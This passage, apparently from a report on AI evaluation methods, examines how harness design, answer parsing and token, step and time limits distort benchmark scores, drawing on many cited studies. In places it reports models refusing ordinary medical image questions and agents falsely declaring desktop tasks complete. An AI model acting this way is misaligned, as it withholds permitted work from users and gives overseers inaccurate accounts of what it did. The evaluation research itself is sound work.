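| CaP-X | Generated code | 44% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | VLA, continuous motions | 39% |
| GR00T, fine-tuned | VLA, continuous motions | 35% |
| Goal-VLA | An agent supervises a VLA | 13% |

The results differed most for the chess piece. Gemini placed it in all 20 attempts through Show-Harness, while RATS succeeded in 8 and CaP-X in 4. RATS did better with the banana, putting it in the bowl 8 times out of 10, compared with 6 for Gemini through Show-Harness.

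These results don't isolate the effect of the interface. Gemini 3.1 Pro is Chen and colleagues' default model, so CaP-X and RATS may have used it too, but they do not confirm this in the paper or its appendix. If those two systems used a weaker model, some of the 32-point lead over RATS is due to Gemini. Even with the same model, the systems would differ in how they plan, use memory and recover from mistakes.

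The comparison with π0.5 and GR00T is better controlled. These two models and Qwen3.5-2B all learned from the same 164 demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues recorded as directional steps for Qwen and converted to continuous motions for the others. Better demonstrations therefore can't explain Qwen's 47-point lead over π0.5, but the three models also differed in design and earlier training, so directional steps may not explain all of it. A cleaner test would keep Gemini, the prompt and the cameras fixed and have the model write distances instead of commands.

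### Names, symbols and written conventions

Chen and colleagues isolated one part of the interface, the labels on the six directional commands. They varied whether the labels were meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, and whether the prompt explained what each command did. In each condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 20 attempts to put the block or the banana on the plate.

| Labels | With written conventions | Without written conventions |
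|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names | The default, which solved 20 of 20 attempts at these tasks in the main test | Usable, but less efficient |
| Arbitrary symbols | Nearly as good as the default | 1 of 20 attempts |

The conventions mattered more than the names, which add little once the convention is written down. One reason may be that even a word such as "forward" is ambiguous when a camera faces the robot. In Show-Harness, "forward" moves the hand towards the bottom of the workspace picture, and a model given only the name might well interpret it as the opposite.

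In the condition with neither names nor conventions, Gemini had to try each symbol, compare the pictures before and after, and record the action it inferred. It got 23.3% of these mappings right, which is hardly better than chance. If it recorded all six mappings in each of the 20 attempts, it got 28 of 120 right, while random guessing would get about 20.

The one success in 20 is therefore a poor measure of robot control. The model controlled the robot well with the same symbols once it knew their meanings, so the low score reflects an inability to work out those meanings. An evaluator might reasonably want to measure that ability, since real machines sometimes have unlabelled buttons, but should report it separately from robot control.

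The models in Guruprasad and colleagues' study faced a similar problem with the maze switches, which the prompt in the main test did not explain. In Show-Harness, an explanation removed nearly all of the failure, which makes it more plausible that one would have helped with the switches. However, moving a robot's hand is far more familiar than opening a distant gate.

### Step size, plans and memory

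The length of a step limits how precisely any model can act. If the hand can stop only at points 2 cm apart, it may end up to 1 cm from the ideal position along each axis. For stacking blocks and inserting pegs, Chen and colleagues shortened the step from 2 cm to 1 cm. Gemini's success rate rose from 60% to 82% and the fine-tuned Qwen's from 40% to 65%, with the same commands and no further training. π0.5 had a success rate of 18% on these tasks, which rose to 62% after extra training on fine movements. On ordinary tasks, using only short steps caused more attempts to run out of time, while using only long steps made the hand overshoot.

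The researchers also removed or changed other parts of the harness on the five tasks that used a plate:

| Version | Success with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Default | 96% |
| One move per turn at all times | 96%, with more calls to the model |
| Several moves per turn at all times | 74% |
| No recovery after a failed grasp | 72% |
| No division into stages | 60% |

Without stages, the model often dragged an object towards the plate instead of lifting it. Without recovery, it carried on after closing the gripper on nothing. Forcing it to commit to several moves at once lowered the score by 22 points because it could no longer correct itself near the object. Over 98% of responses from the frontier models tested contained a valid command, so invalid output was not the problem. Letting the models reason for longer mostly saved steps and did little to improve their success.

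Removing the list of recent actions also lowered success, because the hand began moving back and forth between two positions until time ran out. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported a similar result from the robot benchmark RoboColiseum (*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*). The system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had its history, but in two when it did not. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts are too few to estimate the size of the effect. In another RoboColiseum test, removing feedback about how far each movement had missed its target lowered success from 90% to 80% and raised the average number of decisions from 16.7 to 35.6.

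A short memory seems to be enough. When Berman and colleagues kept just the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that got significantly worse on the robot-arm tasks, and some models improved. The first turn was essential, because without it the models stopped following the basic conventions of the interface and got stuck in loops. This agrees with the result on unexplained symbols.

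### Newer models and the remaining zeros

The scores in *Claude plays robotics* date from July 2026, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since. By November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two of them at the top of its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested frontier models that month on a simulated humanoid of the same type, through harnesses built for coding agents. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. It then attempted ten new scenes for each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without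 moving a package. Berman and colleagues had asked their models to make a collapsed robot stand up, a different task, so the two studies don't measure progress on any one skill.

No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. The interface does work for some tasks, because Astra scored perfectly on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But cloth and dishes may need finer control of the fingers than it allows. If a human programmer could load the laundry with the same controls and camera, as Fu and colleagues' programmers did for the CaP-X tasks, the zero score on laundry would be much stronger evidence that the models lack the ability.

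## What happens when a correct answer is given in the wrong format?

Invalid outputs were rare in Show-Harness but are much more common in other tests. In a September 2026 study of particle-physics images, the scoring program could not read 88% to 100% of the responses to a short prompt, so all four VLMs scored below 1%. Repairing the format raised their scores only to about the level of guessing. In other studies, a similar repair raised a score from near zero to 80% or more.

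### How a parser reads an answer

A parser looks for the answer in an agreed place, such as the last line or a named field in JSON (a standard text format for structured data). It then converts the text there to a standard form and checks that it is an allowed answer. The parser of *UHR-Micro* (2026), a test on high-resolution images of the Earth, accepts different wordings of the same option but rejects a response that names conflicting options. Counting questions need exactly one whole number. An invalid or empty response scores zero.

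Every rule for extracting an answer relies on an assumption about how models write. Suppose a question asks how many whole eggs there are in three boxes of 12 if 5 in each box are broken, and a model writes: "Each box has 12 − 5 = 7 whole eggs, so three boxes have 21." A parser that takes the last number gets 21 and marks the response correct, but one that takes the number after an equals sign gets 7 and marks it wrong. A parser that needs a special marker before the final answer finds nothing and records an invalid output. If the model had added "(7 per box)" at the end, the last-number rule would have failed too.

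The three rules that Verma applied to one set of mathematics answers disagreed for much the same reasons. The rule that searched for an equals sign or phrases such as "final answer" gave the lowest score, and often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The rule that required a marker counted 33 fewer answers as correct than the last-number rule, because some responses continued after the marker.

### Format failures in cybersecurity tests

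Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models and 48,662 questions. The audit concerns text models, so it provides no evidence about vision. VLMs also answer in text, though, and their answers go through the same kinds of parser. The audit and Verma's experiments include examples of five failures:

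- Unexpected label. Hacking groups have several names, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. Scores for naming an attacker differed by up to 70 points between scoring rules, some of which accepted aliases and related groups.
- Extra text. A model called Primus-Merged explained its answers instead of giving a letter. The parser took the first answer letter it found in the explanation, and the model scored 48 points below its peers.
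- Copied placeholder. One prompt showed the answer format with a placeholder where the answer belonged. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, Primus-Merged continued the instructions, and two other models returned mostly nothing. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed it.
- Chat-template mismatch. A chat template is the set of markers that a harness puts around the user's message. Verma's multiple-choice scorer, which looked for the answer letter in the wrong place, did not suit the template. The mismatch cost Qwen3-14B about 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B 12.6 and Mistral-7B 1.6, so a scoring method that works for one model may fail for another.
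- Empty response. One benchmark stopped every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so the parser received no answer. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before parsing, raised its score by 85.9 points.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark without answering any questions. The benchmark allowed five output tokens, but the hosting service required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The parser then searched the error messages for answer letters, and a few happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

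A parsing failure can also produce a perfect score. On one task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded invalid outputs from the score, so the model got 100%. Counting them as failures gives 0.2%. Neither number is a good estimate of the model's ability, since it scored 70.9% with Berriche and colleagues' standardised harness.

These are extreme cases. Among the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points. The largest was 79.7 points, for Primus-Merged, which scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to. A bad parser lowers most models' scores only slightly but reduces a few to almost zero, so an evaluator who checks the parser on one or two models can easily miss the problem.

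With the standardised harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking of at least one benchmark. The harness also changed prompts and token limits, so parsing alone doesn't explain those moves. It uses a language model to read the answers, and the researchers present it as a diagnostic tool, not the one correct way to score.

### When repairing the format exposes a real limit

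*Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Soualah and Amira, 2026) tested VLMs on jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The task is to name the process that produced a jet, such as the decay of a Higgs boson into two bottom quarks. There are ten possible labels.

The model receives one 224-by-224-pixel image, divided into four panels. The colours in the panels show how the momentum is distributed, which kinds of particle carry it, how far from the collision point their tracks start, and the particles' electric charge. The test set has 24,000 simulated jets, split equally among the labels, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

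The researchers tried two zero-shot prompts on four small open-weight vision-language models. The short prompt was just "What is the JetClass truth label?", so the model had to guess that the label for a Higgs boson decaying into bottom quarks is "Hbb". The explicit prompt listed the ten labels and gave the exact JSON format. The researchers then trained the models on up to 200,000 other jets and tested them again with the short prompt.

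| Model | Invalid outputs, short prompt | Invalid outputs, explicit prompt | Accuracy, explicit prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.78% | 0% | 9.88% | 72.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.12% | 0% | 10.57% | 73.13% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 100% | 64.94% | 3.33% | 74.18% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99.91% | 0% | 10.00% | 75.05% |

With the short prompt, no model scored above 0.97%. With the explicit prompt, three of the models gave no invalid outputs, but their accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. PaliGemma2-3B still gave mostly invalid outputs, probably because it was a raw pretrained model, while the other three had been trained to follow instructions. About 9.5% of its valid answers were correct, which was no better than the other models.

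The three models with valid outputs must have used just one or two labels for almost all the jets. The study reports their average F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. They scored between 1.83% and 2.87%. Random guessing would give 10%, and giving every jet the same label would give 1.8%.

The format error therefore hid a second failure. An evaluator who saw only the short prompt's results might have blamed the parser for every wrong answer, while one who saw only the explicit prompt's results would not have known that the format had been a problem. Training raised accuracy to between 72% and 75%, which shows that the pictures contained useful information. For PaliGemma2-3B, training on 50,000 jets with all four panels gave 68.80% accuracy, compared with 57.50% when three of the panels were blank.

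Neither prompt explained what the colours or the labels meant. The result shows that these models could not classify the jets from the picture and a list of labels, but they might have done better with a prompt that included some physics. Zhang, Soualah and Amira did not test such a prompt or any frontier model.

### Equivalent questions with different scores

Even when a model's answer is readable, it can depend on how the evaluator asked the question. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) gave medical images to four open-weight VLMs, two of which had extra medical training. They asked about each image in six ways, such as "Is this image normal?" or a choice between two options. They used 100 images for each disease, half of them healthy or benign, so guessing would score 50%.

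MedGemma, one of the medical models, identified 56% of the chest X-rays correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and "No Pneumonia" was option B, and 75% when the options were reversed. Its accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it recognised all 50 healthy X-rays both times, but only about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and about 25 with the second. Verma found a larger effect in a text model given five solved examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on the same 1,000 questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of those examples.

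McLaughlin and colleagues describe accuracy swings of up to 20 points between equivalent wordings. Refusals caused even larger drops. Gemma answered 56% of the X-ray questions correctly when it chose between "Pneumonia" and "No Pneumonia". When the question was "Does this image contain pneumonia?", it declined to answer 84 times out of 100, so its accuracy fell to 15%. It got 15 of its 16 answers right, but it may have answered only the easy cases, so this doesn't show that it could have diagnosed the other 84.

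LLaVA-Med, the other medical model, scored 50% on pneumonia with all six wordings. Its F1 scores show that, for each wording, it gave every X-ray the same diagnosis. On the hardest task, recognising breast cancer in tissue samples, most of the models stayed close to chance even when the question was reworded.

### Matching an expert's action exactly

Tests of actions can count even fewer answers as correct. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang et al., 2025) introduced MultiNet v0.2, which used recordings of expert agents playing 16 simple video games. The model was given a frame and had to predict the expert's next action. A prediction scored only if it matched the expert's action exactly, so predicting up and then right counted as two errors if the expert had gone right and then up.

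GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also had to give a probability for every possible action, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. Anything else was an invalid output. GPT-4o and the robot model Pi0 FAST often failed to give a valid action, more than 80% of the time on some games. GPT-4o's precision improved notably when the researchers left out its invalid outputs, but it still ranked below OpenVLA, another robot model.

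OpenVLA had no invalid outputs, but this is not evidence that it understood the games, because its software forced every prediction into the allowed range. Its most frequent choice was "do nothing", which was in the middle of that range in most of the games. The researchers suspect that "do nothing" was also the default label for expert actions outside a game's list, which would have rewarded OpenVLA for choosing it.

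MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, the later version with the maze tests, executes the model's actions instead of comparing them with a recording, so any route to the goal counts. Because both the models and the scoring have changed, these 2025 results are best treated as historical.

### A correct click in the wrong units

Tests of computer use often ask a model where to click. In the ScreenSpot benchmarks, a click counts as correct if it lies inside a box around the target, measured in the original image's coordinates, as *PixelOne* (2026) explains. Many VLMs give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, whatever the size of the image. The harness then has to convert them:

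pixel position = model's answer ÷ 1,000 × image width or height

Suppose a screenshot is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and the "Save" button covers 1,400 to 1,480 across and 860 to 900 down. The model answers (750, 815) on a scale of 0 to 1,000, which converts to pixel (1,440, 880), in the middle of the button. If the scorer reads the answer as pixels, the click lands 690 pixels too far left and counts as a miss. The model would miss nearly every target except some near the top left corner, where the two scales give almost the same position.

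*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of systems that detect malicious instructions in images, ran into this error. Models had to draw a box around the evidence and were scored from 0 to 1 on its overlap with the correct box. When the researchers read the coordinates as pixels, almost every model scored below 0.01, which made the task look impossible. They had to identify each model's coordinate format and convert its answers before they could measure how well it located the evidence.

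No single coordinate conversion works for every model. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which uses phone screenshots, prompts Claude for coordinates in a 705 by 1,567 frame, two other model families for real pixel coordinates, and the rest for coordinates on a 1,000 by 1,000 scale. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on clinical software, divides the coordinates from Qwen3-VL and several other models by 1,000 but leaves those from AGUVIS and UGround unchanged because they already range from 0 to 1.

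Converting a model's coordinates correctly doesn't always fix a low score. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a medical detail by comparing several scans, and scored the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B scored 4.42 when they read its answers as pixel coordinates. In a separate run with reasoning switched off, reading the answers on a 0 to 1,000 scale raised the score to 13.30. The same model reached 77.24 after training on the task, so the units explain only a small part of its low score. Many of its original boxes were degenerate or copied.

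*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models now score 93% to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, which uses ordinary screens. A near-zero score from a recent model on such a test is therefore a good reason to check the coordinates first. Some of the leading models' remaining errors are scoring errors. For example, clicking a checkbox's label ticks the box, but the click may fall outside the area marked as the target. Yuan and colleagues propose executing the click and checking whether it has the same result as clicking the target.

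### Forcing a format or reading free text

Evaluators can prevent most invalid outputs by using software that blocks any token that would break a required format such as JSON. Alternatively, they can ask for JSON in the prompt, or let the model write freely and extract the answer afterwards. Verma compared these options on 200 school mathematics problems with three text models.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
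|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third. Forcing JSON lowered all three scores, but only Llama-3.1-8B's dropped sharply, and the experiment doesn't show why. An evaluator who forced JSON on all three would have removed every formatting error but underestimated Llama by more than 25 points.

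Forcing a model to use the required format doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct. In a test of function calls, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of readable calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote readable calls, and forcing the format did not change their accuracy of about 55%.

A model allowed to respond in free text may avoid answering. Across all four diseases, MedGemma was correct 36% of the time when it could answer freely and 68% when the prompt asked for one word, while its refusals fell from 38% to 1%. Asking for one word also raised LLaVA's accuracy from 17% to 58%. McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort the responses into correct, incorrect and refused, because matching simple text patterns missed too much.

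They also had the VLMs describe each image in detail and had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from the description. This removed the refusals but recovered little performance. MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia was 70%, about the same as its average over the six direct wordings with the one-word instruction. Gemma's F1 score on skin cancer rose by 23 points to 65%, still below the 67% it would get by calling every image cancer. Because GPT-5.1 is a stronger model and does part of the diagnosis, even a large gain could not be credited entirely to the VLM.

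For most tests, it seems better to let the model reason freely and ask for a short final answer in a stated format, without enforcing that format. If evaluators keep the raw responses, as Berriche and colleagues recommend, they can apply a second extraction rule without running the model again. They should also publish the share of invalid outputs, so that readers can tell whether low scores come from wrong answers or from answers that couldn't be extracted.

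Whether an invalid output should count as a failure depends on what the test is for. None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to measure how well a model follows a format, so losing answers to formatting was a measurement error. If a model will send commands to real software that rejects malformed ones, a malformed command is a failure, unless the finished product would force the model's output into the correct format.

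## When do token, step and time limits produce failures?

A response can also lack an answer because the harness stopped the model before it reached one. Evaluators set limits to control cost, and they commonly use four kinds.

| Limit | What happens when the model reaches it | What the evaluation usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | The text stops, often in the middle of the reasoning | No readable answer |
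| Tokens per attempt | The harness stops calling the model | The work submitted so far, or nothing |
| Environment steps | The episode ends wherever the agent happens to be | An unfinished task, worth zero without partial credit |
| Wall-clock time or cost | The harness closes the session | An unfinished task, even if a slow server caused the delay |

### Responses that stop before the answer

Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at each token limit. The large jump in results came from truncation, meaning that responses stopped when they reached the limit.

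| Tokens allowed per response | Truncated responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the token limit further did not help. In a second sweep, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven answers, but it corrected none and made one correct answer wrong. The higher limit barely lengthened responses, from an average of 290 tokens to 293.

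A limit that suits one mode of a model may be far too low for another. With its thinking mode on and a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Verma's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that evaluators often copy such limits from set-ups for models that answer immediately.

Interrupted reasoning can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67% of a set of competition mathematics problems without reasoning, but 17% when the token budget cut its reasoning short. VLMs also lose accuracy when their reasoning is cut short. Scores fell when *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its experiments with a limit of 300 tokens.

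A low score under a tight limit doesn't show that the problems need long answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut a small Qwen model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048, and its average score dropped from 62.4 to 31.9. After the model was trained to reason more briefly, it used about 2,000 tokens per response and stayed within 1.4 points of its original score.

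### Why finished responses are a biased sample

The effect of truncation on a score follows from a simple sum:

score = share finished × accuracy among finished + share truncated × accuracy among truncated

Truncated responses often earn no credit, but some do. At Verma's 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% of all responses were correct. At least 18% of the truncated responses must therefore have earned credit, probably because the model had already written its answer before reaching the limit.

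*GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, tested Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 128,000 tokens per response. The model produced some code in 465 of 500 runs, and 71.8% of those runs passed. The other 35 runs scored zero, so the overall score was 66.8% (0.93 × 71.8%).

Accuracy among finished responses can overstate a model's real ability, because harder problems usually take longer and the finished responses are therefore mostly to easier problems. Suppose a test has 60 easy problems, which the model gets right 95% of the time using 500 tokens each, and 40 hard problems, which it gets right half the time using 3,000 tokens each.

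| Token limit | Problems finished | Score | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 | 77% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 57% | 95% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | None to measure |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the score is 20 points too low and the accuracy among finished responses is 18 points too high. The true figure lies between 57%, which counts every truncated response as wrong, and 97%, which counts every one as right, but this range is too wide to be very useful.

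In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's responses to binary addition problems ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Leaving those responses out would have raised the model's normalised accuracy by up to 0.58 at some problem sizes.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between finished and truncated responses as a quick way to judge whether truncation deserves attention. On one group of tasks, 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses were truncated, and these had a pass rate 45 points lower than finished ones, so truncation could have lowered the overall pass rate by up to 22 points. The product is an upper bound because some of the truncated responses would have been wrong anyway. In the invented example, the product is 38 points, but the real loss is 20.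 Running the truncated items again with a higher token limit gives a much better estimate.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about output limits began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). The paper tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

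In every puzzle, accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. A second puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. In a small trial, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and nearly all the programs were correct.

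The River Crossing objection is decisive for those puzzles. The program test is weaker evidence because the algorithm is a textbook example. Writing it down shows that a model knows the method but not that it can carry out thousands of moves without a mistake.

Output length can't explain where the collapse began. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) finds that performance on the Tower of Hanoi declines sharply at about eight disks, where listing the moves takes only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped on their own, since one output included "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested the puzzle with 30,000 tokens. No response was truncated, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.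 The zeros on a single curve can therefore have different causes, since the limit made success impossible only above 12 or 13 disks.

### Larger budgets for whole attempts

Agents call a model many times in one attempt, so a generous limit on each response may still not allow enough tokens for the whole task. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six frontier models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark.

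To make such long attempts possible, they used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a model-written summary. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it reported only that the answer had been saved.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
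|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The TerminalBench gain is small partly because the usual limit was already high. All six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens.

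Some of these gains come from extra guesses. An attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, but a user who couldn't check the answers wouldn't know which one to pick. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submission was correct and 8.3 points when it wasn't. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Giving the model feedback is reasonable for code that a user can test, but much harder to justify for expert questions.

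Newer models usually gained more from the large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress between generations. The study is weak evidence about visual work because nearly all of its tasks consist of text, although the full version of Humanity's Last Exam includes some questions with images.

### Step limits in visual tasks

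The closest visual counterpart is a web-browsing test. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products, to carry out in a real browser by looking at screenshots. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks with 100 steps and 76.5% with 200.

Opus used all 100 steps on 39% of the tasks. In its zero-score runs, it most often kept collecting information and never began the document the user had asked for. A time limit could have had the same effect. Since 100 steps took about 30 minutes, a 15-minute limit would have stopped Opus after about 50 steps.

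The small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B completed one of 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and no more by step 200, while Opus went from about 10% to 64.5% on the same tasks. Only 10.5% of Qwen's runs used all 200 steps, so even if all of those had eventually succeeded, its score would have been 11.8%. Qwen mostly switched between tabs without making progress. The step limit was not its main problem, although a different interface might still have helped.

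In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 361 desktop tasks. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 helped most of the models little or not at all. Fewer runs ended at the limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring that it had finished. Showing the models one earlier screenshot helped much more, raising average success from about 18% to over 25%, because without it they repeated actions they had already taken.

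Frontier models' scores can also stop rising as the step limit increases. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of them whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps.

At the other extreme, a step limit can force a score of zero. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tested agents that move through simulated surroundings and normally allowed three steps more than the shortest route. With no spare steps, one wrong move makes the attempt fail, and zero-shot success was 0%. Success rose steadily as the number of spare steps increased to six. The step cap in Guruprasad and colleagues' maze tests was far looser.

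The effect also varies between tasks within one benchmark. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work on 3D scenes, increasing the step limit from 10 to 150 raised overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with articulated objects, which have moving parts, changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points. The ranking of the agents changed as the limit rose.

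### Equal limits and unequal use

Giving every model the same limit does not give them the same resources. In *OSWorld 2.0*, all the agents in this table had up to 500 steps per task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average steps | Average actions | Output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | $76.10 |
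| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 95 | 150 | 37,000 | $25.50 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 327 | 327 | 71,000 | $2.40 |

A limit of 100 steps would have affected the two versions of Opus very differently, even though the model is the same. A limit of $10 per task would have stopped Opus and GPT-5.5 early in most tasks but had almost no effect on MiniMax M3.

A model that takes few steps isn't always efficient. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests office work in healthcare, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the fewest steps because it tended to give up when it struggled. GPT-5.4 also took few steps, but it often performed several actions in each one.

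Equal token limits can favour models that reason briefly. In the coding runs of *GVS5H*, two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150 of 500 runs. Qwen scored 66.8%, and the weaker GPT-5.6 model scored 70.4%. With a limit of 250,000 tokens, Qwen scored 70.0%, almost the same as the GPT-5.6 model.

Whether a model is told its limit may also matter. If an agent isn't told that it has ten steps left, nothing prompts it to stop researching and write the document. Jang and colleagues suggest planning that takes the remaining steps into account, but they did not test it. Models can also stop too early if they underestimate the limit, which is Lawsen's explanation for the short Tower of Hanoi answers. Stating the remaining allowance on every turn seems a simple precaution, since it leaves the task unchanged. The model may still exceed the limit,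 however, and Verma warns against assuming that a model will obey a reasoning limit set in the prompt.

### Plotting score against budget

Reports of benchmark results often omit the information needed to judge whether a limit affected the scores. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 reports and found that 42 did not state a token limit, 57 did not state a turn limit and 47 did not state a time limit.

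A score-budget curve supplies what is missing. The evaluator runs each task once with the largest affordable limit and notes how much of the budget the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is then the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. *MyPCBench* (2026) plots computer-use results against steps in this way, and McFadyen and colleagues plot theirs against tokens. They measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the limit:

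slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 counts as weak. In Verma's second sweep, growth is 4.3 at 1,024 tokens and zero at 2,048. For Opus 4.6 on the web tasks, it is about 106 at 200 steps. No score can rise by 106 points, so growth must slow soon as the limit increases, but the 200-step limit was clearly still lowering Opus's score.

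A flat curve is harder to interpret. On a simulated attack on a company network, the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. A curve can also flatten because something else in the interface limits the model, as the missing screenshots did for Lee and Choi's agents.

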